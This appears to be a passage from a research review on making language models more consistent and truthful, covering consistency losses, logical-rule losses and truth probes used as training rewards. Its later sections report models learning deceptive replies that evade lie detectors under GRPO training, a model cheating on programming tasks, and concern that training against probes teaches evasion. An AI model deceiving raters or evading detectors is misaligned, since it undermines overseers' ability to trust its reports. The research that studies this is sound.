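Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used nearly the same loss. They finetuned MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Used alone, the loss trained the model to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Adding a term that rewards correct answers fixed this, but that term requires labels. The share of paraphrases that changed the model's answer fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On a second set of images, that share fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. As with BERT, consistency improved far more than accuracy.

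### Why pretraining might be the right time

Elazar and colleagues argue for adding a consistency loss during pretraining because ordinary pretraining does not reward consistency. Wikipedia and Reddit may contradict each other, and a model can predict both well by using a passage's style to guess which claim comes next. Much of what it learns this way carries over into finetuning. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency could emerge from scale alone, but point out that contradictions persist even though developers have nearly used up the easily available text. Neither group supports its argument with an experiment that compares adding the loss early with adding it later.

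Adding a consistency loss during pretraining might also address Burns's worry that a model might not represent whether some sentences are true, even if it has the relevant knowledge. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, understands its games at a superhuman level, but nothing connects that knowledge to language. If a language model had the same problem, a probe would find no representation of truth, and later finetuning would have little to strengthen. Burns thought that adjusting the training could fix this, and expected it to be much easier than getting the model to state the truth. A consistency loss is one such adjustment, but Burns did not specifically propose it, and whether it would connect the model's knowledge to language is untested.

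### How a truth direction can form without a special loss

A model may form this link anyway for facts that appear in its training text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a passage that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat. This would explain why tracking truth helps a model predict text, as Burns had argued it does.

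They looked for this clustering in news articles, and found that two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because the label marks events that the article presents as not having happened, and a statement like "the bank did not fail" may be true.

The stronger evidence comes from a toy model. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with a single layer on sequences of two facts, such as "France's capital: Paris; Churchill's nationality: British". In a share ρ of the sequences both answers are right, and in the rest both are random. If there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading lowers the model's loss on the second answer by

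H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits. This is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. In a simplified version of the network, the model exploits this as follows:

1. When it reads "France's capital", it adds a vector for the answer it has memorised, Paris, and subtracts a vector for France.
2. When it reads the answer that actually follows, it does the reverse. It adds a vector for the country to which that answer belongs and subtracts a vector for the answer.
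3. If the answer is "Paris", these vectors largely cancel. If it is "Rome", all four remain: minus France, plus Paris, plus Italy, minus Rome. If each has length 1, the total has length 0 in the first case and 2 in the second.
4. A standard step called layer normalisation then rescales the activations to a fixed length. With less left over from a true statement, everything else comes out larger, including the memorised answer to the next question. The model therefore says "British" more confidently after "Paris" than after "Rome".

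Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a linear probe can separate true from false statements after the rescaling but not before it. "True" here means only that an answer matches the one that appeared most often for that subject in training, so a popular misconception would count as true.

When all the weights were trained and 99% of the training sequences were true, the model memorised the answers within the first 1,000 batches and gave them with near certainty even after false statements. The truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false statements. When every training sequence was true, no such direction appeared. If real models behave the same way, removing every falsehood from the training text could also keep them from learning to represent truth.

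Larger models show some of the same behaviour. Two false sentences before a statement made Llama-3-8B about 4.5 times less likely to complete it correctly than two true ones did. Ravfogel and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They measured how often it completed a fact correctly, and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true:

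| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 |
| 143,000 (end) | 87.5% | 0.831 |

In Pythia, memory for facts and the truth signal grow together, without the toy model's clear separation into two phases. The researchers also found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, so a different mechanism is probably responsible.

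### Why it might be too early

The Pythia measurements support the most basic objection to an early consistency loss, that an untrained model has no beliefs to make consistent. After 1,000 steps, the model had learned almost no facts and the probe did no better than chance. A network that gives every prompt the same vague distribution also already satisfies the paraphrase loss. Elazar and colleagues found a hint of this among models trained on different amounts of text. A model trained on 1 million tokens was more consistent (37.1%) than those trained on 10 million (29.8%) or 100 million (31.5%), although its accuracy was only 11.2%. That model also had fewer parameters, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for the difference.

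This objection applies only to the start of training. Pythia had much of its eventual factual knowledge by step 20,000, 14% of the way through, so a developer could turn the loss on around then. No experiment has compared different starting points, so the best one is unknown.

The compute needed to apply the loss throughout pretraining is a concern, though this is based on arithmetic rather than measurement. ParaRel averages between eight and nine wordings per relation, so a batch of eight facts means processing about 70 sentences. That is trivial for three relations and a small model, but in a run over trillions of tokens, the same compute could be used to train on more text. Applying the loss only occasionally would take less compute, but might also weaken its effect.

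The penalty may also conflict with the main task, since predicting posts on a conspiracy forum requires predicting false claims. In the toy model, tracking truth is useful only because it lets the model lower its confidence in the right answer after a false statement. A loss that required the same answer after true and false passages would penalise that behaviour, and might weaken the truth direction it was meant to strengthen. This is also an argument rather than an experimental result, and it applies less to paraphrases that have no surrounding passage. BERT's accuracy did not fall when both terms were in the loss, but that test used short facts, not text full of errors.

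### Pretraining runs that target factuality

No developer appears to have published a large pretraining run with a truth-consistency loss. Two 2026 projects trained for factuality by continuing the pretraining of existing models, but they used other training signals.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used a stronger model as a judge. A 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model read part of a document and wrote 16 continuations of 128 tokens each. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored these for quality and factual errors, treating the document's real continuation as correct. Training then made the highest-scoring continuation more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. The average score on factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, compared with 44.0 after ordinary continued pretraining.

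This method needed no new human labels for each passage, but it isn't label-free in Burns's sense, because the training signal comes from human text and from a judge that had already been finetuned. The same judge also graded several of the tests. The gain was smaller, from 22.4 to 27.7, on the stricter of two TruthfulQA multiple-choice scores, which don't depend on the judge. The continued pretraining runs used 64 GPUs for 2,000 steps. Tan and colleagues also pretrained models from scratch, but those runs used one continuation per passage instead of 16 and targeted safety, not factuality.

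The other project, from Alibaba, used labels openly. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer facts from a database to the false answers the models had been most likely to give. The researchers blame many errors on common facts crowding out rare ones. If a corpus mentions Brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as Brand B's blue ones, a model may learn that shoes are red. A paraphrase loss would not catch this error, since the model would answer "red" however the question was worded.

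On PopQA, a test of mostly obscure facts, the method raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 13.1% to 37.7%. The training examples also came from PopQA, so the gain largely measures how well the model memorised them. As with BERT, the method needed the text-prediction term, and accuracy fell to 9.7% without it.

Liu and colleagues chose pretraining because they expected knowledge to be harder to change after finetuning. They tested this by applying the same method to a version of Qwen3 already finetuned to follow instructions. Its accuracy on PopQA rose by 22.5 points, compared with 24.6 for the pretrained version. On a second set of facts, the gains were 23.5 and 25.6 points. The pretrained version gained more in both cases, but only by about two points. If consistency losses behave similarly, a developer would lose little by waiting until after finetuning.

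## Losses built from logical rules

A paraphrase loss compares a model's answers to a single question, so it can't use the model's answers about birds to correct its answers about albatrosses. Logical rules connect different statements. If a model answers that an albatross is a bird and that every bird is an animal, but also that an albatross is not an animal, at least one of the three answers is wrong. Several groups have turned such rules into training losses, and their results depend heavily on whether some of the statements have trusted labels.

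### From a rule to a loss

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) finetuned models with the semantic loss, which works for any rule built from "and", "or", "not" and "if". They asked the model whether each statement in the rule was true and took the probability it gave to "yes". From these probabilities, they computed the probability that the answers satisfy the rule. The loss is the negative logarithm of that result.

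Take the rule "if A then B", and suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.4. Treating the two answers as independent, there are four possible combinations:

| A | B | Probability | Satisfies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | Yes |
| True | False | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | No |
| False | True | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | Yes |
| False | False | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | Yes |

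The rule holds with probability 0.46, so the loss is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78. Raising B from 0.4 to 0.8 increases the probability to 0.82 and cuts the loss to 0.20. Lowering A from 0.9 to 0.3 has the same effect, so the rule alone doesn't determine which belief was wrong.

However, this loss pushes B up four times as hard as it pushes A down, measured on the log-odds scale, ln[p/(1 − p)], on which a network produces its probabilities. This is mostly because the same change in log-odds moves a probability near 0.5 further than one near 0 or 1. If A were a misconception that the model rated as very likely true, training would mainly raise the probabilities of A's false consequences.

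The independence assumption can also cause errors. Let A be "this coin will land heads" and B be "this coin will not land tails". Both should have a probability of 0.5, and the rule "A implies B" should have a probability of 1. The formula instead gives the rule a probability of 0.75, which produces a loss of 0.29. The model can remove that loss only by becoming more certain than it should be. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can bias what a model learns.

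### Known facts as anchors

The main experiments remove the ambiguity about which belief to change by supplying the truth value of A. If A is known to be true, only the first row of the table counts, so the probability is 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. Lowering p(A) to 0.3 now raises the loss to 2.12, while raising p(B) to 0.8 lowers it to 0.33. If A is known to be false, only the last two rows count, and their sum is 1 − p(A). The loss then trains the model to reject A and has no effect on B.

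The supplied facts are labels, so this is a form of supervised training. When A is known to be true, the loss is −ln p(A) − ln p(B), the same as in ordinary supervised training if someone had labelled both statements true. The rule provides the label for B. This saves work if a few facts and general rules imply many other facts, but it still requires a trusted source.

Calanzone and colleagues warn that training on incorrect rules can damage a model's consistency and fluency, and that someone could use false rules to steer it towards chosen conclusions.

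### Results on entities outside the training set

The facts and rules came from BeliefBank, a collection of simple statements about animals, plants and objects. The training set has 1,072 labelled statements about seven entities. Combining these with 2,224 general rules gave 14,005 specific rules, such as "if an albatross is a bird, then an albatross is an animal". The test set has 12,636 statements about 85 entities. Because most statements are false, the researchers measured factual accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model accepts most of the true statements and few of the false ones.

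Macaw-Large is a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. Training it on the labelled premises and the rules raised its F1 on the test entities from 0.81 to 0.96, and the share of implications its answers satisfied from 0.83 to 0.99. ConCoRD, an earlier method that leaves the model unchanged and uses a logic solver to correct its answers, scored 0.91 on both measures.

Ordinary finetuning on the same labelled premises did far worse, with an F1 of 0.03. About 90% of the labels were "false", and the model learned to reject almost everything. A baseline trained on equal numbers of true and false statements would have been a fairer comparison. With 75% of all the labels, including those for conclusions, ordinary finetuning reached an F1 of 0.97 and the logical loss reached 0.95, so the rules seem to help mainly when labels are scarce.

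The researchers then finetuned Llama-2-7b with LoRA, using three versions of the loss. The first used only the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, which needs no labels. The second used implications with known premises, and the third combined the two. The scores below are averages over four ways of wording the prompt. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, here from Wikipedia, so lower is better.

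| Training | Factual F1 | Implications respected | Negations respected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 52.3 |
| None, with examples in the prompt | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 52.3 |
| Labels only | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 116.9 |
| Negation rule only | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 62.2 |
| Implications with known premises | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 67.2 |
| Both rules with known premises | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 62.2 |

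The combined loss gave the most consistent model overall, ahead of Llama-2-70b without this training, whose answers affirmed both that an albatross is an organism and that it is not. Calanzone and colleagues describe fluency as unharmed, which seems generous because perplexity rose by 19%, though training on labels alone more than doubled it.

Training on implications alone gave the best factual score, but the model then gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. It had apparently learned to ignore the word "not". A model's consistency with a rule left out of the loss can get much worse while its consistency with the others improves.

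The run with only the negation rule is the closest to an unsupervised consistency loss, and it did not make the model more truthful on average. Results varied with the answer format. When the model had to answer "true" or "false", or "yes" or "no", which are probably the formats used in training, it respected 92% and 100% of negations, but its F1 rose only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44 and from 0.37 to 0.44. With "correct" or "incorrect", and "right" or "wrong", both F1 and the share of negations respected fell to about 0. A model could get such results in the first two formats by accepting every plain statement and rejecting every statement containing "not".

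Calanzone and colleagues also tested for transfer to EntailmentBank, a set of reasoning chains on topics such as why melting ice keeps its mass. The answers of the model trained on implications were consistent with 98% of the steps, however long the chain. But every statement in this test is true, so a model that always says "yes" would get a perfect score. With yes-or-no prompts, this model answered "yes" 2,557 times, never answered "no", and gave 78 unusable answers.

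The model trained on both rules respected about 69% of the steps. The untrained model respected 87% on the shortest chains and about 60% on the longer ones. With true-or-false prompts, the model trained on both rules called 1,756 of the 2,635 true statements false, compared with 1,742 before training. Its factual gains on BeliefBank evidently carried over poorly to other subjects. The researchers suggest that the success on unseen BeliefBank entities may come from their similarity to the training entities.

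Results were better on a test closer to the training data. Llama-2-7b learned facts and rules about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and then answered questions about 432 narrower ones. Its F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72. The untrained model scored 0.47 when given examples in the prompt.

### Letting the model write the implications

An earlier method doesn't need a database of rules, because the model writes its own. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, noted that a model that can't say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died may still work it out when told the years of his birth and death. Their method uses this ability to produce training data:

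1. The model starts from seed statements, which it can write itself, and generates further statements that each seed implies or contradicts.
2. It estimates the probability that each statement is true. A program then finds the most probable way to label the seed and its relatives true or false without breaking any of these relations.
3. The researchers finetune the model on the statements labelled true. For fact-checking, they also train it to answer "false" to the others.

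With the probabilities from the earlier example, the program would label both A and B true, because 0.36 is the largest of the three permitted values. If the model gave A only 0.6 and B 0.1, the most probable permitted combination would be that both are false (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36), so the seed itself would get a new label. The semantic loss raises the total probability of all permitted combinations, whereas deductive closure training commits to one of them before finetuning begins. (A later method searches for coherent labels across a whole dataset; see "Finetuning on labels chosen for coherence".)

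With trusted seeds, the program fixes their labels as true and discards any generated statement that conflicts with them. Akyürek and colleagues compared the two approaches using Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a test of true and false claims about people, places and things:

| Method | Trusted labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no finetuning | None | 71.7% |
| Finetuning on the model's own likely seeds | None | 80.0% ± 4.6 |
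| Adding implications and contradictions, without checking consistency | None | 77.5% ± 2.8 |
| Full method | None | 83.5% ± 3.0 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 20 claims | 77.2% ± 5.4 |
| Full method with trusted seeds | 20 claims | 80.6% ± 3.1 |
| Full method with both kinds of seeds | 20 claims | 84.9% ± 0.9 |

The fully unsupervised version raised accuracy by nearly 12 points, and adding trusted seed claims raised it by only another 1.4. The run with only trusted seeds generated 40 statements, while the unsupervised run trained on 586, so comparing them doesn't show that trusted seeds are worse than the model's own. The method is also not quite unsupervised, because the prompt that elicits the model's probabilities contains a few labelled examples.

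Finetuning only on seeds that the model already rated as likely to be true, without any logic, accounted for 8.3 of the 11.8 points gained, and the difference between that run and the full method is within the margins of error. The seeds also accounted for most of the improvement in consistency. On 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, the untrained model accepted both claims in 34.4% of pairs, compared with 20.4% after finetuning on the seeds alone and 19.2% with the full method. Selecting for consistency does seem to matter once the model has generated implications and contradictions, since accuracy was 6 points lower without it.

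Akyürek and colleagues also proved that a simplified version helps under two conditions. The model's seed answers must be right with probability at least p*, and seeing a correct related answer must multiply the chance of answering the new question correctly by at least 1/p*, on average. For example, if 80% of the seeds are right, a correct seed has to raise that chance by at least a quarter, such as from 40% to 50%. The proof leaves out the consistency check and assumes that the model is already mostly right, which is least certain on the questions that people can't check.

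In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on altered facts from MQuAKE, a test of whether a model applies new information to related questions. After 1,000 changes, the model answered 4.1% of the follow-up questions consistently with the changes when trained with ordinary finetuning, and 15.4% with the best version of deductive closure training. The altered facts were false, and the method spread them through the model's other answers just as it would spread true information, so its results depend heavily on the seeds. Akyürek and colleagues warn that people could use it to produce consistent misinformation, and that it may perpetuate errors the model already makes.

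### Successors in 2026

For some problems, the logical relations between answers can guide training without labels. In *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a language model write several solutions to each problem, and trained a small separate network to judge them from the model's activations. Their loss adds two rules to the CCS loss: solutions with the same final answer should get the same score, and exactly one of the different final answers should be right. With Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, the method chose the right answer 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for taking the most common answer and 83.2% for a version trained with labels.

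The rule that exactly one answer is right mattered most. Without it, the network tended to score every solution 1 when it was followed by "This is a true answer" and 0 when it was followed by "This is a false answer". The rule works because two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, but it assumes that one of the model's attempts is correct, which was true for about 91% of the school maths problems when Qwen-2.5 made ten attempts. Much of the accuracy also came from voting, in which the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer are added up. When Wang and colleagues instead chose the answer with the single highest-scoring solution, the method did no better on average than taking the most common answer. As with CCS, the language model's weights stayed unchanged.

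Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a language model and measured how much the logical term contributed. They had GPT-5.1 search the web and forecast real events, along with related events that Claude Opus 4.7 had proposed. They then used LoRA to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to revise each group of forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. The loss gave roughly equal weight to three terms: the error against the actual outcomes, the distance from the original forecasts, and violations of the laws of probability. On later questions, the Brier score (the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome) fell by 9.3%, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%.

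The logical term made the forecasts more consistent, but the gain in accuracy did not depend on it. When Yuan and colleagues trained again without it, the error still fell by 9.7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result with it. Inconsistency fell much less than it had with the term, by 52% on rules about probabilities adding up to 1 and by 37% on rules about one event implying another.

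Yuan and colleagues use an election to explain why consistency needn't improve accuracy. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the adjustment makes the first forecast wrong when it was already right.

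Always making the smallest adjustment needed for perfect consistency reduced the forecasts' error by 2.8%, while having GPT-5.1 make them perfectly consistent increased it by 4.0%. The trained model could do better because it had learned from real outcomes and could use the evidence in the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, although its forecasts remained almost as consistent.

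## Using a truth probe as the training reward

In reinforcement learning, a truth probe on a language model's activations can serve as the reward model, which scores the answers, rather than as a term in the loss. Training then favours answers that the network appears to represent as true, even if no human rater could check them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models*, a 2023 Cambridge master's thesis by Augustas Macijauskas, tested this with label-free probes and with probes trained on labels. Only a probe trained on labels led to a clear improvement, but several other parts of the experiment changed at the same time.

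### From activations to a reward

The method uses two language models. The policy answers the questions, and training changes its weights. The other model, UnifiedQA-v2, is a question-answering model whose weights stay fixed and whose activations supply the reward. Training repeats these steps:

1. The policy answers a yes-or-no question.
2. A program puts the question and answer into a template that asks whether the text is truthful. The answers "yes" and "no" turn this into a contrast pair.
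3. UnifiedQA-v2 processes both versions, and the program records its activations at the last token, a₊ and a₋.
4. The probe computes the reward, r = σ(w · (a₊ − a₋)), where w is the probe's list of weights and σ squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1.
5. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely.

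A penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from its original behaviour:

total reward = r − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and original policies assign to answer y after prompt x. If training raises an answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.9 and β is 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × ln 1.5, or about 0.08. The average of this logarithm over the current policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so researchers call this a KL penalty.

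Macijauskas trained the probes on statements made from labelled datasets. For example, a program added "This movie review is positive" to a film review, and swapped in the wrong label about half the time. The label-free probe was VINC, which performed about as well as CCS and was faster to fit. The supervised probe was an ordinary logistic regression. Their AUROC scores on three sets of statements were:

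| Statements | Size of UnifiedQA-v2 | VINC | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine datasets combined | 3 billion | 0.625 | 0.878 |
| Nine datasets combined | 11 billion | 0.662 | 0.908 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3 billion | 0.750 | 0.969 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 11 billion | 0.815 | 0.966 |
| Questions about a sentence (QNLI) | 3 billion | 0.536 | 0.940 |
| Questions about a sentence (QNLI) | 11 billion | 0.582 | 0.962 |

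The reinforcement learning runs used the 3-billion-parameter version to save memory. Its probes were slightly weaker than those on the larger version, except for the supervised probe on film reviews, which did about equally well on both.

### Rewards that rose without better answers

The first policy was GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. With VINC and the combined data, its average reward rose from 0.451 to about 0.49, still below the 0.5 that Macijauskas expected from random guessing. On film reviews alone, the reward rose from 0.466 to 0.540, but accuracy rose only from 52.9% to 53.8%.

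Switching to the supervised probe raised the reward further, from 0.515 to more than 0.625, while accuracy fell to 51.8%. The policy mostly did not answer the questions. When asked for the sentiment of a review, it wrote fragments such as "Sparse arrays". Neither probe had learned to judge nonsense, and the supervised probe gave nonsense more extreme scores, which Macijauskas thinks reinforced it more strongly. The supervised probe had an AUROC of 0.969 on well-formed statements, so performing well on test data does not guarantee that a probe will provide a useful reward.

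### The runs that worked

Macijauskas then switched to two versions of Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot finetuned on conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna already did well on several of the datasets, so Macijauskas chose a new task, QNLI, in which the model must judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Macijauskas also changed the prompt to instruct the model to reply only "Yes" or "No", and cut off its replies after two tokens.

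Vicuna still sometimes gave answers other than "Yes" or "No", and the probe scored these almost arbitrarily. The program therefore gave them a fixed reward of −1 instead of a probe score. Because the probe's scores lie between 0 and 1, even a wrong "Yes" or "No" now received a higher reward than any other answer.

Training used LoRA on some of the matrices in Vicuna's attention layers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the setting in the thesis trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. These changes could not affect UnifiedQA-v2, so the policy could raise its reward only by giving different answers. Accuracy changed as follows:

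| Test | Vicuna v1.3, before → after | Vicuna v1.5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI, with the training prompt | 58.3% → 81.2% | 69.0% → 87.0% |
| QNLI, with the standard prompt | 55.8% → 60.3% | 68.5% → 70.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 47.0% → 48.6% | 49.9% → 51.4% |
| Average of four general benchmarks, including TruthfulQA | 55.9% → 56.5% | 57.9% → 58.5% |

The gains on QNLI were 22.9 and 18.0 percentage points (the thesis gives the first as 22.3%). Training took at most 8,192 examples and two hours on eight GPUs. With the standard prompt, the gains were only 4.5 and 2.0 points. Much of what Vicuna learned therefore depended on the prompt wording used in training.

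Macijauskas takes the gains on TruthfulQA as a sign that truthfulness improved more generally. The gains are small, and the thesis reports no error bars or repeated runs for them. In a 2023 blog post about the project, Macijauskas notes that many people would not accept TruthfulQA as a good measure of hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up.

Every training run collapsed before completing one pass through the roughly 95,000 available examples. The LoRA weights became invalid numbers, the model produced nonsense, and the reward fell to −1. Smaller batches delayed the collapse, and lower learning rates did not reliably prevent it. The reported scores come from the last checkpoints saved before the collapse.

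### What caused the improvement

Macijauskas concludes that current label-free probes are too weak to serve as the reward and that supervised ones are necessary. But the training runs don't isolate the effect of the probe, because the policy, dataset, prompt and rule for invalid answers also changed between the failures and the successes. GPT-2 XL failed with the supervised probe too, and the thesis reports no run that trained Vicuna with a label-free one. Better evidence against label-free probes is how poorly they separated correct from incorrect answers. On QNLI, VINC's AUROC of 0.536 was barely better than guessing. On film reviews set aside for reinforcement learning, VINC and CCS both gave correct and incorrect answers heavily overlapping scores, even with the 11-billion-parameter model.

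The successful runs also relied on a lot of supervision. The probe was trained on 10,000 labelled QNLI examples, and UnifiedQA-v2 had already been trained on the reading-comprehension dataset that QNLI is derived from. Macijauskas did not compare the method with finetuning Vicuna directly on the same 10,000 labels. The experiment therefore shows that a probe on one model can teach another model a task, but not that the training brought out knowledge Vicuna already had, or that it would work on questions without reliable labels.

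### When a lie detector produces honesty

A frozen reward model can still reward falsehoods that it fails to detect. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests when this happens. It introduces DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 conversations in which an assistant has some private information and a user asks about it. In one conversation, the assistant works for an app that recently recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation has a truthful reply and a deceptive one, which directly contradicts the assistant's information.

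The detector was a logistic regression on the middle-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with labels on 5% of the data. It helped to label the rest. Cundy and Gleave assumed that ordinary raters prefer a lie if they don't notice it, and that a more careful reviewer checks anything the detector flags. They gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The probability that the simulated rater prefers the truth is then

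P(truth preferred) = exp(R_truth) / [exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie)]

The rater picks an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. The same formula gives about 12% for a detected lie, although the paper states 5%. A lie that the detector misses always earns the highest reward, so any honesty that training produces arises despite the incentives.

They compared two training algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs of replies. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several new replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The scores come from a reward model trained on the labelled pairs. Because GRPO trains on new replies, the model can discover ones that the detector misses.

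With GRPO, the result depended sharply on the share of lies that the detector caught. When it caught 95%, only 8% of the trained model's replies in a sample of 100 were deceptive, but when it caught 57%, 93% were deceptive. Below a detection rate of around 70 to 75%, most replies were deceptive and went undetected. DPO was much less sensitive to the detection rate, and its deception rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors, including 15% with one that caught 82% of lies.

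The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to mostly undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Llama's developers had already trained it to be honest, but the same penalty could preserve dishonesty in a model that started out dishonest.

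Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, training algorithms that explore little, strong regularisation towards an honest model, and a separate detector kept out of training. They used one dataset and simulated raters, and trained and tested the detector on the same kind of conversation. Larger models tend to have more accurate detectors, but may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. Developers of reasoning models increasingly use weaker KL penalties, which would remove one of the safeguards.

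### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, has since used probes as rewards for long factual answers, which may contain dozens of claims. It trained Gemma-3-12B-IT with four probes. Two find factual claims and estimate whether each is false. The program then asks the model to keep, retract or correct each suspicious claim, and the other two probes score its retractions and corrections. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly using web search, supplied the labels for all four probes.

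The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma, so the model being trained can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. The total reward is the probe's score multiplied by the frozen model's ratings of whether the text is clear and on topic, which discourages text that only scores well on the probes.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of that did not come from the change to the model's weights:

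- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from retracting or correcting the false claims themselves.

Inserting the untrained model's own corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. The 10 points are therefore the relevant figure for a developer who wants a more truthful model without running probes alongside it. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce hallucinations by saying less. Its scores on most general benchmarks barely changed, though MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

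Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with Gemma's own written judgments. For each false claim, they sampled 256 possible corrections or retractions and chose the best using either the probes or Gemma's ratings. The ones chosen with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. This fits the idea that a model's activations contain information about truth that is missing from its answers, although the probes had an advantage because they were trained on Gemini's labels. Scoring 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini and web search.

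After training, the reward probes chose corrections equally well whether they used the original model's activations or the trained model's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probes, but say this could change with more training. Gemini also graded the final answers, so the evaluation would probably miss any systematic errors in its labels.

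*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that look up documents before answering. Its reward comes from the strength of signals in the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The network that turns these signals into a reward also stays frozen, so the standard for a good answer does not shift during training. (Other methods reward a model's confidence in its answers and need no probe; see "Training a model on its own confidence".)

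### Keeping a probe as a test

Like the participant who warned Burns about training against a measure, many researchers think developers should keep probes out of training. If a lie detector supplies the reward, a low lie score may mean only that the model has learned to evade the detector. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes two well-known versions of this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and in 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on such tools "the Most Forbidden Technique".

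One reader of a related post by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, added that it matters whether the detector is applied to the model's answers, its written reasoning, or its activations. A developer who trains on the answers can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations, but one who trains on the activations has nothing deeper left to check.

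In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) describe a case where a probe remained useful when it was not part of the reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from some facts and rules. They rewarded the model for answering that the conclusion follows, even when it gave no valid proof. In some runs, the model learned to give this answer almost every time. A linear probe fitted before training could still detect when the answer was false.

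However, a probe can become less accurate even when it is kept out of training. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of this research, describes experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks. Even with no probe in the reward, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe detected the cheating perfectly, so the information was still in the model, but training that probe required newly labeled examples of the cheating.

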